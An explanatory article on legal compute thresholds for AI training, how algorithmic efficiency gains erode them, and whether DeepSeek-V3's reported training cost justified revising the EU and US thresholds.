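# Emergency revision of AI compute thresholds after sudden efficiency gains

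## What compute thresholds do and why efficiency gains loosen them

A compute threshold is the amount of computation used to train an AI model at which a legal duty or prohibition takes effect. The European Union and three American states have written such thresholds into law, and researchers have proposed them for treaties. Lawmakers use computation as a proxy for what a model can do because developers can estimate it before training starts and outsiders can check it afterwards. As developers learn to get more out of the same computation, models below a fixed threshold become more capable. This usually happens gradually, but occasionally a single advance brings years of improvement at once. The threshold may then need an emergency revision, which is a change made well before the next scheduled adjustment.

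### Counting training compute

Training a neural network means repeatedly showing it data and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) this takes, where each operation is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or multiplication. It is easily confused with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, illustrate the difference with Nvidia's A100 chip, which runs at 312 trillion operations per second and therefore performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

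For language models there is a rule of thumb:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens (word fragments). For each parameter, passing one token through the model takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameter takes roughly four more, which makes about six in total. *Training compute* (Sayssa, 2025) quotes the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, which also describe compute as typically proportional to parameters times training examples. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives an example that fits the factor of six, in which a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

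A mixture-of-experts model uses only a few groups of its parameters for any given token. The idle parameters add no arithmetic, so N must be the number of active parameters. Training a model with 600 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 600 billion in the calculation would give 5.4 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model above the European threshold.

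If a developer keeps the parameter count secret, an outsider can estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the hours they ran, their rated speed and the share of that speed they actually reached. In another of PPC Land's examples, a model used 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which implies that the chips ran at about half their rated speed.

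Experts and regulators still disagree about which computation should count toward a threshold. The preamble to the EU AI Act includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large initial run, partly because fine-tuning usually added around 1% to the compute. But they also report that improvements made after pre-training can raise capability as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, so a count limited to pre-training can miss large gains. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommend counting all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in the released model, with specific exclusions.

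### Reporting thresholds and compute caps

Developers may train models above a reporting threshold, but they must give notice, run tests or take safety measures. A compute cap bans all training above it. The European and American thresholds are reporting thresholds.

In the EU the figure is 10^25 FLOP. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above it has "high-impact capabilities", which Erben and colleagues gloss as capabilities matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. According to the guidelines of the European Commission (2025), fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the power to impose them began on 2 August 2026. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed other parts of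 it, but Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the duties on the largest models kept their timetable. (A lower European figure, 10^23, helps to identify which models are general-purpose in the first place, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. It has no bearing on systemic risk.)

California, New York and Illinois set their thresholds at 10^26, ten times the EU's. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, used the same figure. California's law has been in force since January 2026 and New York's applies from 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026. The main duties under its law start in 2028, and National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* describes Illinois as the first state to require annual independent audits.

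Compute caps so far exist only as proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that regards superintelligent AI as an extinction risk. Under the treaty, states would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP, and any further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP. Developers would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve them in writing. (The commentary on this treaty article describes reporting without approval, which contradicts the article itself.) Runs below 10^22 FLOP, an amount that sixteen H100 chips reach in about a week, would be free of oversight.

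The drafters deliberately set the cap low to allow for later efficiency gains. It is below the roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP that went into DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art when they wrote. They describe their numbers as best guesses and let a technical body change them.

An outdated threshold does more harm as a cap on training than as a trigger for reporting. If a reporting threshold is too high, the authorities won't be told about some capable models, though they may learn of them in other ways. If a cap is too high, a developer can lawfully train a model that the treaty was meant to prevent. Setting the threshold too low is also worse under a cap, because it stops harmless research, whereas a low reporting threshold only adds paperwork. Heim and Koessler recommend compute thresholds only as an initial filter, after which tests of the model itself decide what safety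 measures it needs. Under a cap, that second step is impossible because the model hasn't been trained yet. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capability directly, but they fall back on compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training.

### How fast efficiency grows

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. Researchers usually express its growth as the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls each year. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the range of estimates at 3× to 60×. Compounded over two years, that range becomes 9× to 3,600×.

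Much of the gap between these estimates comes from measuring different things. The 3× figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which measured how much compute language models from 2012 to 2023 needed to reach a given accuracy in predicting the text in standard test sets. The 60× figure comes from a 2025 analysis by Aaron Scher, the lead author of the treaty draft, which measured how much less compute later models need to match an earlier model's results on broad capability tests. Later developers can copy published methods and learn from the outputs of stronger models, so catching up should take less compute than getting there first. Older work on image recognition gives lower figures. One study, cited in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), found that the compute needed to match a well-known early model fell 97.7%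 between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7× a year. Another found that the compute needed halved every nine months, or about 2.5× a year.

Catching up is arguably the right thing to measure for a threshold, because a regulator who has seen a dangerous capability in a large model wants to know when somebody could reproduce it with less compute than the threshold. But the 60× figure is a single estimate at the top of a wide range, so writing it into a statute would be rash.

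Discussions of "falling training costs" often mix cheaper chips with more efficient algorithms. Pilz and colleagues combine the two on purpose in a measure they call compute efficiency, the performance gained per dollar of training investment. In this measure, hardware price performance converts dollars into operations, and algorithmic efficiency converts operations into performance. Only algorithmic efficiency affects how much capability fits under a threshold counted in FLOP. Cheaper chips let more people afford to train models up to that threshold.

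### Two effects of a gain

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of rising efficiency. The access effect is that a given performance takes less investment, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that a given investment yields more performance, so the best-funded developers can achieve more with the compute they already have. In their illustration, as efficiency improves, a large investor attains a new capability first, a company with a moderate budget attains it later, and an individual eventually does too, by which time the large investor has attained something better.

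A reporting threshold still works fairly well under the performance effect, because the largest runs remain above it and the authorities still learn of them. The access effect undermines it, because models with the capability that once justified the threshold start to appear below it. Both effects cause problems under a cap. Large developers that would otherwise use more compute can train up to the limit, and each efficiency gain lets them lawfully build more capable models.

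In their model, Pilz and colleagues first assume constant budgets, equal access to new methods, and no use of models trained by others, then relax these simplifications. In practice, leading companies increase their spending faster than the rest and have become reluctant to publish their methods. This keeps them further ahead, and the secrecy means that regulators may not learn of a large gain for some time. Releasing a model's parameters narrows the lead by giving the capability to people who never paid for the training.

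### Keeping a threshold current

Suppose lawmakers set a threshold T at the compute needed for some capability, and an advance then cuts that requirement by a factor of g. Developers can now reach the capability with T/g, so the threshold must fall to T/g to keep tracking it. If the threshold stays at T, it permits g times as much effective compute (compute adjusted for efficiency gains) as when it was set. This factor g is the overshoot. The calculation assumes that the gain is the same at every scale of training. If the gain varies with scale, g should be measured near the threshold.

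The table below applies this relation to the current figures. The 7.2× column assumes an efficiency gain as large as the one from the introduction of the transformer, the network design behind modern language models.

| Threshold today (FLOP) | After a 3× gain | After a 7.2× gain | After a 60× gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 (California, New York, Illinois) | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
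| 10^25 (EU) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| 10^24 (MIRI draft, prohibition) | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.4 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^22 |
| 10^22 (MIRI draft, monitoring) | 3.3 × 10^21 | 1.4 × 10^21 | 1.7 × 10^20 |

Erben and colleagues advise the EU against trying to make a threshold track a fixed capability, because efficiency gains make that ever harder. They would instead use it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time. T/g doesn't apply to a threshold of that kind, which might even have to rise as the leading developers use more compute. Heim and Koessler give other reasons to raise a threshold: models above it may turn out to pose little risk, or the burden may start to fall on small developers. These are good arguments when the threshold is a filter that directs scrutiny at the frontier. They are much weaker for a cap, or for any rule aimed at a specific danger, since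 a model that could help build a biological weapon does not become safe because twenty better models exist. Society may have built defences in the meantime, but someone would have to show that it had.

Regulators can keep a threshold up to date in two standard ways. A decline schedule lowers it each year by a factor fixed in advance. In a periodic review, an authority reassesses it at regular intervals, such as every year. Erben and colleagues propose regular reviews for the European threshold, which Article 51(3) of the AI Act allows. Scher and colleagues give the arithmetic for a schedule, although they apply it to chip clusters: if efficiency grows 3× a year, the size of cluster that inspectors need to monitor also shrinks 3× a year. On such a schedule, the draft's prohibition at 10^24 would fall to today's monitoring line of 10^22 in a little over four years. If efficiency grew 60× a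 year, it would take less than fourteen months.

Both methods work when progress is steady. A schedule can follow it if the factor is about right, and a review can correct the factor using several years of data. Heim and Koessler (2024) thought the link between compute and risk might well shift gradually. Scher and colleagues are more worried about jumps and give the transformer as an example. Ho and colleagues estimate that this one invention cut the compute required by 7.2×, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

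A threshold that falls 3× a year would offset the normal trend but not a jump of that size. The extra 7.2× would remain year after year unless later progress ran slower than the schedule. A yearly review would eventually catch the error, but if the jump came the day after a review, the overshoot would start at 7.2× and, as the usual trend continued, grow to about 22× before the next one. Models trained in that interval would be lawful and would still exist after the threshold was lowered.

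The size of a jump is also hard to measure when it happens. Researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, but the 7.2× estimate dates from 2024. An authority that wants to act between reviews has to estimate g from the first results, which usually come from the developer.

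## Checking a claimed breakthrough: DeepSeek-V3's training cost

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its language model DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and put the cost of training it at $5.576 million. The number became famous a month later, when the company released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%, a reaction that Dario Amodei, who runs the American competitor Anthropic, called baffling in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. An authority in charge of a compute threshold would have needed to know whether the claim was physically possible, how many FLOP the reported cost represented, and how much of the saving went beyond the ordinary trend.

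### From dollars to FLOP

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists how many GPU-hours each stage of training took on Nvidia H800 chips. A GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
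| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 is an assumed rental price. DeepSeek used its own cluster of 2,048 chips, so it never paid this rental cost. The company also states that the total excludes earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data. Much of the public missed these limits. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* at first objected that the widely cited numbers were "not yet true". An edit then clarified that the objection was to the public reaction, since DeepSeek had stated the limits itself.

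For a compute threshold the price is a distraction anyway. At $4 an hour the cost would double without a single extra operation. What matters is that V3 has 37 billion active parameters (out of 671 billion) and that DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb for training compute then gives:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek's own engineers, gives a slightly higher figure of 250 billion operations per token, or 3.7 × 10^24 in total. That figure is for passages of 4,096 tokens and presumably includes the work of relating those tokens to one another, which the rule of thumb ignores. The two later training stages took less than 5% of the hours and hardly change the result. By either estimate, V3's training compute was roughly a third of the EU's threshold and more than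 three times what the MIRI draft treaty would allow.

### Whether the chips could have done it

This number can be checked against the reported hours. Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours, or 9.6 × 10^9 chip-seconds, so 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP works out to about 340 teraFLOP (trillion operations) per second for each chip. An H800's theoretical peak is about 989 teraFLOP per second in the usual 16-bit number format, so the chips would have run at about 35% of peak. The higher count of 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP gives 385 teraFLOP per second, or 39%, which is what Zhao and colleagues report measuring.

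Smaller details are also consistent with the claim. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that each training step processed 15,360 passages of about 4,000 tokens during most of the run. Zhao and colleagues put the time per step at 19.9 seconds. At that rate, the model would process 273 billion tokens a day and reach 14.8 trillion in 54 days, which on 2,048 chips is 2.67 million GPU-hours.

The speed looks ordinary next to that of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model released in July 2024. Its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and, according to Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities*, 30.84 million hours on Nvidia H100s, which also works out to about 340 teraFLOP per second per chip. The chips are comparable, since the H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made with slower connections between chips to comply with American export rules.

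A larger exaggeration would have failed this test. If DeepSeek had claimed the same training in 500,000 chip-hours, each chip would have needed to average over 1,800 teraFLOP per second, almost twice its 16-bit peak. DeepSeek's actual claim passes, but that doesn't prove it true. Both papers come from DeepSeek, and a developer inventing figures could make them agree. Anyone can download V3 and count its parameters, but as Amodei notes, outsiders cannot verify the number of tokens. They also cannot see whether a developer discarded an earlier run.

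The reported GPU hours limit how wrong the token count can be. To reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in those hours, DeepSeek would have had to train V3 on 45 trillion tokens, with chips running about three times as fast as Meta's. V3 could therefore be above the threshold only if DeepSeek also understated its hours. A reviewer should keep that possibility open, because a low compute figure makes the engineers look good and can also keep a model below a threshold.

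### Fewer operations or cheaper ones

DeepSeek used several techniques to lower the cost of training V3. Some reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given capability. The others only make each operation faster or cheaper, so they don't allow a more capable model to stay under a threshold measured in FLOP.

| Technique | How it works | Fewer training operations for the same capability? |
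|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | In most layers, each token passes through 8 of 256 specialised subnetworks, plus one that all tokens share | Yes, and this is the main saving |
| Multi-token prediction | During training, the model also predicts the token after the next one | Yes, modestly |
| Latent attention | The model keeps its record of earlier text in compressed form | No; it mainly saves memory when the model is in use |
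| 8-bit arithmetic | The chips multiply shorter numbers | No; each operation is faster |
| Communication scheduling | The chips exchange data while they compute | No; the chips spend less time idle |

The mixture of experts reduces the work per token. Zhao and colleagues put that work at 250 billion operations for V3, compared with 394 billion for Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, which both use all their parameters for every token. A well-known weakness of the design is that the model may keep sending tokens to the same few experts, so the rest learn little and their chips sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adjusts the selection of experts slightly, making overloaded ones less likely to be chosen and underused ones more likely. In the company's tests on models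 with a billion parameters, this lowered the prediction error from 2.258 to 2.253, so it adds only a little to the saving.

Multi-token prediction requires some extra computation but lets a model learn more from each token. DeepSeek tested it by training pairs of models with and without it. In the larger pair, with 229 billion parameters, the score on a programming test rose from 44.5 to 53.7, while the score on a broad knowledge test fell from 67.5 to 66.6. Ordinary text prediction barely changed. The gain is real but uneven, so it would be hard to express as a single factor.

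Latent attention helps mostly after training. V3 stores about 70 kilobytes for each token of a conversation, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B, which makes it much cheaper to serve. During training, DeepSeek recalculates some of the compressed data to save memory, which adds operations. The 8-bit format doubles the theoretical speed of a multiplication but doesn't reduce the number of operations. In trials, the error of models trained with it stayed within 0.25% of that of 16-bit versions.

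Better chips likewise reduce the cost of training without changing the number of operations. NVIDIA has since run V3's pre-training on its newer GB300 systems at 1,648 teraFLOP per second per chip, in its own benchmark. At that speed, the run would need about 620,000 GPU-hours instead of 2.66 million. Newspapers could report this fourfold reduction as a breakthrough, but it would not move V3 closer to or further from any compute threshold.

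The two kinds of technique depend on each other. V3's experts are spread across many machines, and without careful scheduling the chips would have spent about as long exchanging data as computing. The engineering that made each operation cheaper also made it practical to use a design that needs fewer operations.

The savings may also vary with the size of the training run. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) asks whether advances carry over between small and large amounts of compute, and Epoch AI reports that the most important innovations in V3 work best at scale. A factor measured at 3 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore be too large for a cap at 10^24, and far too large for a monitoring line at 10^22. However, a cap that limits the benefit of such techniques may not prevent their discovery. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pre-training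 innovations in Llama 3 and V3, estimated the compute used to develop each one, and concluded that even very strict caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Parties to a treaty with a low cap should therefore still expect sudden efficiency gains.

### A step or the trend

An early review concerns only efficiency gains beyond the usual trend. To measure them, a reviewer can divide the training compute of an earlier model of similar capability by V3's, then compare the result with the ratio expected from the trend. If efficiency grows by a factor of r each year and the models are m months apart, the expected ratio is r^(m/12).

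The table does this for two earlier models and four estimates of the trend. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training compute, so the calculation uses an outside estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Earlier model | Actual saving | Expected at 3× a year | At 4× | At 16× | At 60× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, 5 months before V3 | about 11× | 1.6× | 1.8× | 3.2× | 5.5× |
| GPT-4, 21 months before V3 | about 6× | 7× | 11× | 130× | 1,300× |

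V3 was ahead of the 3× trend by a factor of about 7 when compared with Llama, which is about as much as the transformer contributed, but slightly behind the trend when compared with GPT-4. If an authority wanted the EU's threshold to track a fixed capability, the Llama comparison would justify an immediate cut from 10^25 to about 1.4 × 10^24, while the GPT-4 comparison would justify no emergency action.

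Both comparisons are imperfect because the models differ in capability. V3 is more capable than the original GPT-4, so the saving at equal capability must be larger than 6×, by an amount nobody has measured. Llama 3.1 405B is a closer match. On a standard test of text prediction, the kind of measure behind the 3× estimate, V3's base model and Llama's have nearly equal errors (0.548 and 0.542). V3 is clearly better at mathematics, scoring 61.6 to Llama's 49.0 on one test. DeepSeek ran these tests itself, and it had also raised the share of mathematical and programming text in its training data, which may explain part of the lead.

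Llama may have been an unusually inefficient model, and measuring progress from an inefficient model makes the next competent one look like a breakthrough. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* says Llama is widely regarded as a case of "a ton of compute" making up for poor efficiency. The figures for Qwen also suggest that the comparison with Llama overstates the gain. V3 needs only 1.6 times fewer operations per token than Qwen, so if the two had trained on equal amounts of text, most of the apparent gain would disappear. Some would remain, because V3 scores higher on most tests.

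A better method is to compare V3 with the most efficient earlier model of equal capability. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* takes a similar approach. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that set a new low for the compute needed to reach that level, and it estimates that this compute falls by 16× to 60× a year. The natural comparisons for V3 would be GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the training compute for these models. An authority that collects compute figures for models above a reporting threshold could make this comparison, but outsiders in early 2025 could not.

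The trend itself is less settled than it looks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists three estimates that nearly coincide: a halving of the required compute every eight months from Epoch AI, about 4× a year from Amodei, and about 3× a year from Gundlach and colleagues. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if all three measured the same thing. Epoch AI measures the compute needed for a set level of performance, Amodei's number is a guess that seems to include better hardware, and Gundlach and colleagues use the prices of open models, adjusted for cheaper chips. If MIRI's fastest estimate is right, V3 was ahead of the trend by a factor of only 2, even measured against Llama.

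### The dispute over what the cost meant

Amodei made the best-known case that V3 was on trend. Writing in January 2025, he said Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train 9 to 12 months earlier. If costs fell 4× a year, a model as good as Sonnet should by then have cost a third or a quarter as much. He thought V3 was worse than the leading American models by about a factor of 2 in training cost, so a cost about eight times lower than Sonnet's would have been normal. Eight times DeepSeek's figure is about $45 million, which fits his description of Sonnet's cost.

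Amodei's argument depends heavily on the factor of 2. On DeepSeek's own tests, V3 beat GPT-4o in most categories, though it trailed Sonnet in practical software engineering by 42.0 to 50.8. If V3 was as good as the American models, the expected saving was only three- or fourfold, and DeepSeek was probably somewhat ahead of the trend. Amodei also had an interest in the outcome, since he leads a competitor and was arguing for tighter export controls in the same essay. He relied on an Anthropic cost that he declined to state exactly. Because his comparison is in dollars, it is a poor guide to FLOP unless both companies paid similar prices for computing.

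Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, also considered V3 a normal result of progress at about 4× a year. They wrote that nobody should be shocked if costs fell another fivefold by the end of 2025, but credited DeepSeek with reaching this combination of cost and capability first. They criticized the $6 million figure, comparing it to presenting one item on a bill of materials as the price of the whole product. They estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund it grew out of, had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, and that the servers had cost about $1.6 billion.

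These sums matter a great deal to investors but are less relevant to a threshold that counts only the final training run. A regulator who added DeepSeek's research budget to V3's compute would also have to add Meta's to Llama's. The number of chips is more relevant, because it determines what the company can train next. Patel and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 of the chips were H100s or H800s. If DeepSeek could run all of these together as efficiently as it ran 2,048, it could do about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in the same 54 days, well above the European threshold. But the two companies share the chips, which are spread over several sites.

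Other analysts saw V3 as a major break. RUSI's *DeepSeek’s Disruption*, from a British defence think tank, called it a "paradigm shift" and said the most advanced AI no longer depended exclusively on massive computing resources. CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, from a Washington think tank, stressed that DeepSeek had produced R1 at a small fraction of OpenAI's costs despite American restrictions on hardware. Heim and Huang, in *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss*, thought it too early to judge export controls, since effective restrictions had begun only in October 2023. Until then, as Amodei also points out, Nvidia could lawfully sell H800s to China.

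RUSI's wording goes too far, as 54 days on 2,048 advanced chips is still a massive computing resource by most people's standards. But the analysts who called V3 a disruption noticed that a company outside the established group had trained a model close to the American leaders with well under 10^25 FLOP, which the trend argument tends to obscure. This access effect weakens a fixed threshold whether it comes from a sudden step or from two years of steady progress. The trend argument does show that a well-designed schedule could have kept up with the efficiency gains.

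The two camps also disagreed about what developers would do with the savings. Amodei expected them to spend at least as much as before and train better models. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic Progress Likely Spurs More Spending on Compute, Not Less* supports him with a historical parallel. Between 1945 and 2006, the cost of computation fell by a factor of more than a trillion, but American spending on computing rose from a negligible share of the economy in 1959 to about 1% in 2000. If AI follows that pattern, the largest training runs will stay above the reporting thresholds.

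### Learning from other models' outputs

Some of V3's capability may have come from models that took more compute to train. Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek had used data from OpenAI's models, while Amodei took no position. According to TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*, DeepSeek's researchers later acknowledged in a *Nature* paper that V3's training data contained "a significant number" of responses generated by OpenAI's systems. They said the responses had come from ordinary web pages and that they had not set out to copy another model.

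DeepSeek also trained V3 on answers from its own other models, a technique called distillation. To fine-tune V3, it generated solutions to mathematics, programming and logic problems with an internal version of R1, and it trained separate expert models to produce the final examples. The cost table has no line for training or running these models. The EU AI Act's preamble and the narrower counting rule of Erben and colleagues could therefore give different totals for V3.

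How much the source of V3's saving matters depends on the purpose of the threshold. If the aim is to keep a known capability out of reach, the source makes little difference. But a developer at the frontier has no better model to learn from, so the same saving may not be available to it. In that case, an authority that credited all of V3's gain to better algorithms would overestimate how much the same methods could improve the most advanced models. Measuring the algorithmic gain more cleanly would require training a similar model on text from before chatbot answers became common on the web, which is expensive and slow.

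### R1 and later models

DeepSeek reported in the *Nature* paper that training R1 had cost $294,000. That covers only the reasoning training on top of V3, so a developer starting from scratch would have needed about $5.9 million by DeepSeek's accounting. At $2 per GPU-hour, $294,000 buys 147,000 GPU-hours. If the chips had run as fast as in V3's pre-training, R1 would have added about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, or 5%, to V3's training compute. The real figure is probably lower, because much of reasoning training is spent generating trial answers, which uses chips less efficiently.

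For that small addition, DeepSeek got results that Patel and colleagues considered comparable to those of o1, a reasoning model OpenAI had announced only four months earlier. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* mentions this rapid catch-up as one of the puzzles that understanding software progress should help solve. Amodei and SemiAnalysis gave much the same explanation. Reasoning training was new, every company was still spending little on it, and spending a little more produced large gains for anyone with a strong base model. Both expected catching up to become harder as spending grew.

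R1 is harder than V3 to capture with a compute threshold. A review limited to pre-training would show no difference in compute between the two models. Adding R1's own training would raise the total from about 3.3 to 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, an increase that crosses no threshold in the American or European laws. The MIRI draft has a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of an existing model, and R1 would have come close to it or exceeded it.

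DeepSeek's later models have stayed close behind the leading ones. In April 2026 the consultancy TechInsights (2026) described DeepSeek V4 as performing at the level of GPT-5 for a fraction of the cost, on chips made by Huawei. GPT-5 was then eight months old, and Amodei had put V3 seven to ten months behind comparable American models, so the gap seems to have stayed about the same. But V4's low price could come from cheap chips, cheap electricity, thin margins or better algorithms. Without its active parameter count and number of training tokens, a reviewer cannot tell how much of the low price comes from using fewer FLOP.

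## What governments did after DeepSeek

Neither the European Union nor any American authority changed a compute threshold because of DeepSeek-V3. V3's training compute was 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, below both the EU's threshold of 10^25 and the 10^26 that American lawmakers favour. The table lists the main official actions and surrounding events, with the number of days from V3's release to each.

| Day | Date | Event |
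|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3 |
| 18 | 13 January 2025 | The US Commerce Department publishes its AI diffusion rule |
| 25 | 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1; President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110; France asks for a new EU threshold |
| 32 | 27 January | Nvidia's shares fall by about 17% |
| 104 | 9 April | The US government tells Nvidia that it needs a licence to sell H20 chips to China |
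| 138 | 13 May | The Commerce Department announces the end of the diffusion rule |
| 204 | 18 July | The European Commission publishes guidelines that keep 10^25 |
| 219 | 2 August | The EU's duties for general-purpose models begin |
| 277 | 29 September | California enacts SB 53 with a threshold of 10^26 |
| 578 | 27 July 2026 | Amendments to the EU AI Act take effect; 10^25 stays |

Some of the January events can't have been reactions to R1, despite their timing. The Commerce Department published the diffusion rule, which controlled exports of AI chips and models, a week before R1 came out. Trump revoked the executive order on the day of R1's release, but that was also his first day in office, and his party had promised the repeal in its 2024 platform. France made its request in a paper dated the same day as the release, as Bertuzzi and Comte (2025) reported in *EU threshold for AI models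 with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*.

When the market fell on 27 January, no compute threshold in the EU or the United States imposed a duty on anyone. Trump had revoked the federal threshold a week earlier. Companies did not have to comply with the diffusion rule until 15 May or with the European duties until 2 August, and no state had yet passed a law with a compute threshold. An emergency revision that week would not have changed anyone's current obligations, so DeepSeek was an easier test of these institutions than the headlines suggested.

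### The American response

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the federal government. That figure applied only until the Secretary of Commerce defined the technical conditions for reporting, which the order also told the Secretary to update regularly. The Secretary could therefore have lowered the threshold without a vote in Congress. President Trump was also able to revoke the order without Congress, and he did not replace the reporting threshold.

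The diffusion rule was mainly about chips. According to *Silent Saboteurs*, an analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, the rule let 18 countries buy advanced chips freely, continued the effective ban on sales to China and put the remaining countries under caps and conditions. It also restricted exports of the weights (the trained parameters) of closed models that had taken more than 10^26 operations to train. The Commerce Department exempted every open-weight model, meaning one whose weights the developer has published. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, since restricting it would achieve little when anyone could download a better model.

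This exemption could automatically raise the threshold but never lower it. Each time a developer published a stronger open model, as DeepSeek did twice within a month, the rule could release more closed models from control. The Commerce Department assumed that a capability is no longer worth controlling once it is freely available. That is sensible for exports, but it would defeat the purpose of a cap, because a single published model could loosen the limit for everyone.

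Rhodium Group warned that some of the rule's chip limits could become obsolete as AI developed. Two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it was rescinding the rule, saying it burdened American firms and harmed relations with countries in the middle group.

The US government acted faster on chip exports. It had already tightened the controls on 2 December 2024, before V3, by restricting sales to China of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. After R1, Rhodium Group expected the government to extend the ban to weaker chips such as the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the existing rules. The government did so on 9 April 2025, when it told Nvidia that the company needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia said in July that officials had promised to grant such licences, so the restriction lasted about three months in its original form.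 Export controls limit how much computation Chinese developers can buy, but they do not address models that need less of it or change any legal threshold.

The states legislated last and had the most time to consider DeepSeek. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, nine months after V3, followed by New York in December and Illinois in July 2026. All three set the threshold at 10^26. California would have to cut its threshold thirtyfold to cover a model like V3, and even then the heavier duties would apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the nearly final bill, shows that legislators moved away from regulating smaller developers by raising the revenue figure from $100 million and removing models below the compute threshold from the bill's scope. The choice of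 10^26 was therefore part of a deliberate policy of regulating only the largest companies, and is little evidence of how those legislators judged DeepSeek's efficiency.

### Pressure to raise the European threshold

The European Commission considered changing its threshold, although most of the pressure was to raise it. Even before the excitement over DeepSeek, its question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explained that the Commission might change the figure or add thresholds so that the law would keep singling out the most advanced models. The Commission's March 2025 version says almost the same.

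In spring 2025 the Commission saw two developments that affected the threshold, its tech sovereignty spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Out-Law, a publication of the law firm Pinsent Masons. *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* reports his view that developers had probably trained many models with more compute than the threshold, and that DeepSeek had shown they could also reach frontier capabilities with less. The number of large models is a reason to raise the threshold, but DeepSeek's efficiency is a reason to lower it. Regnier said the Commission should adjust the figure over time and supplement it with capability tests, but he did not say whether it should go up or down.

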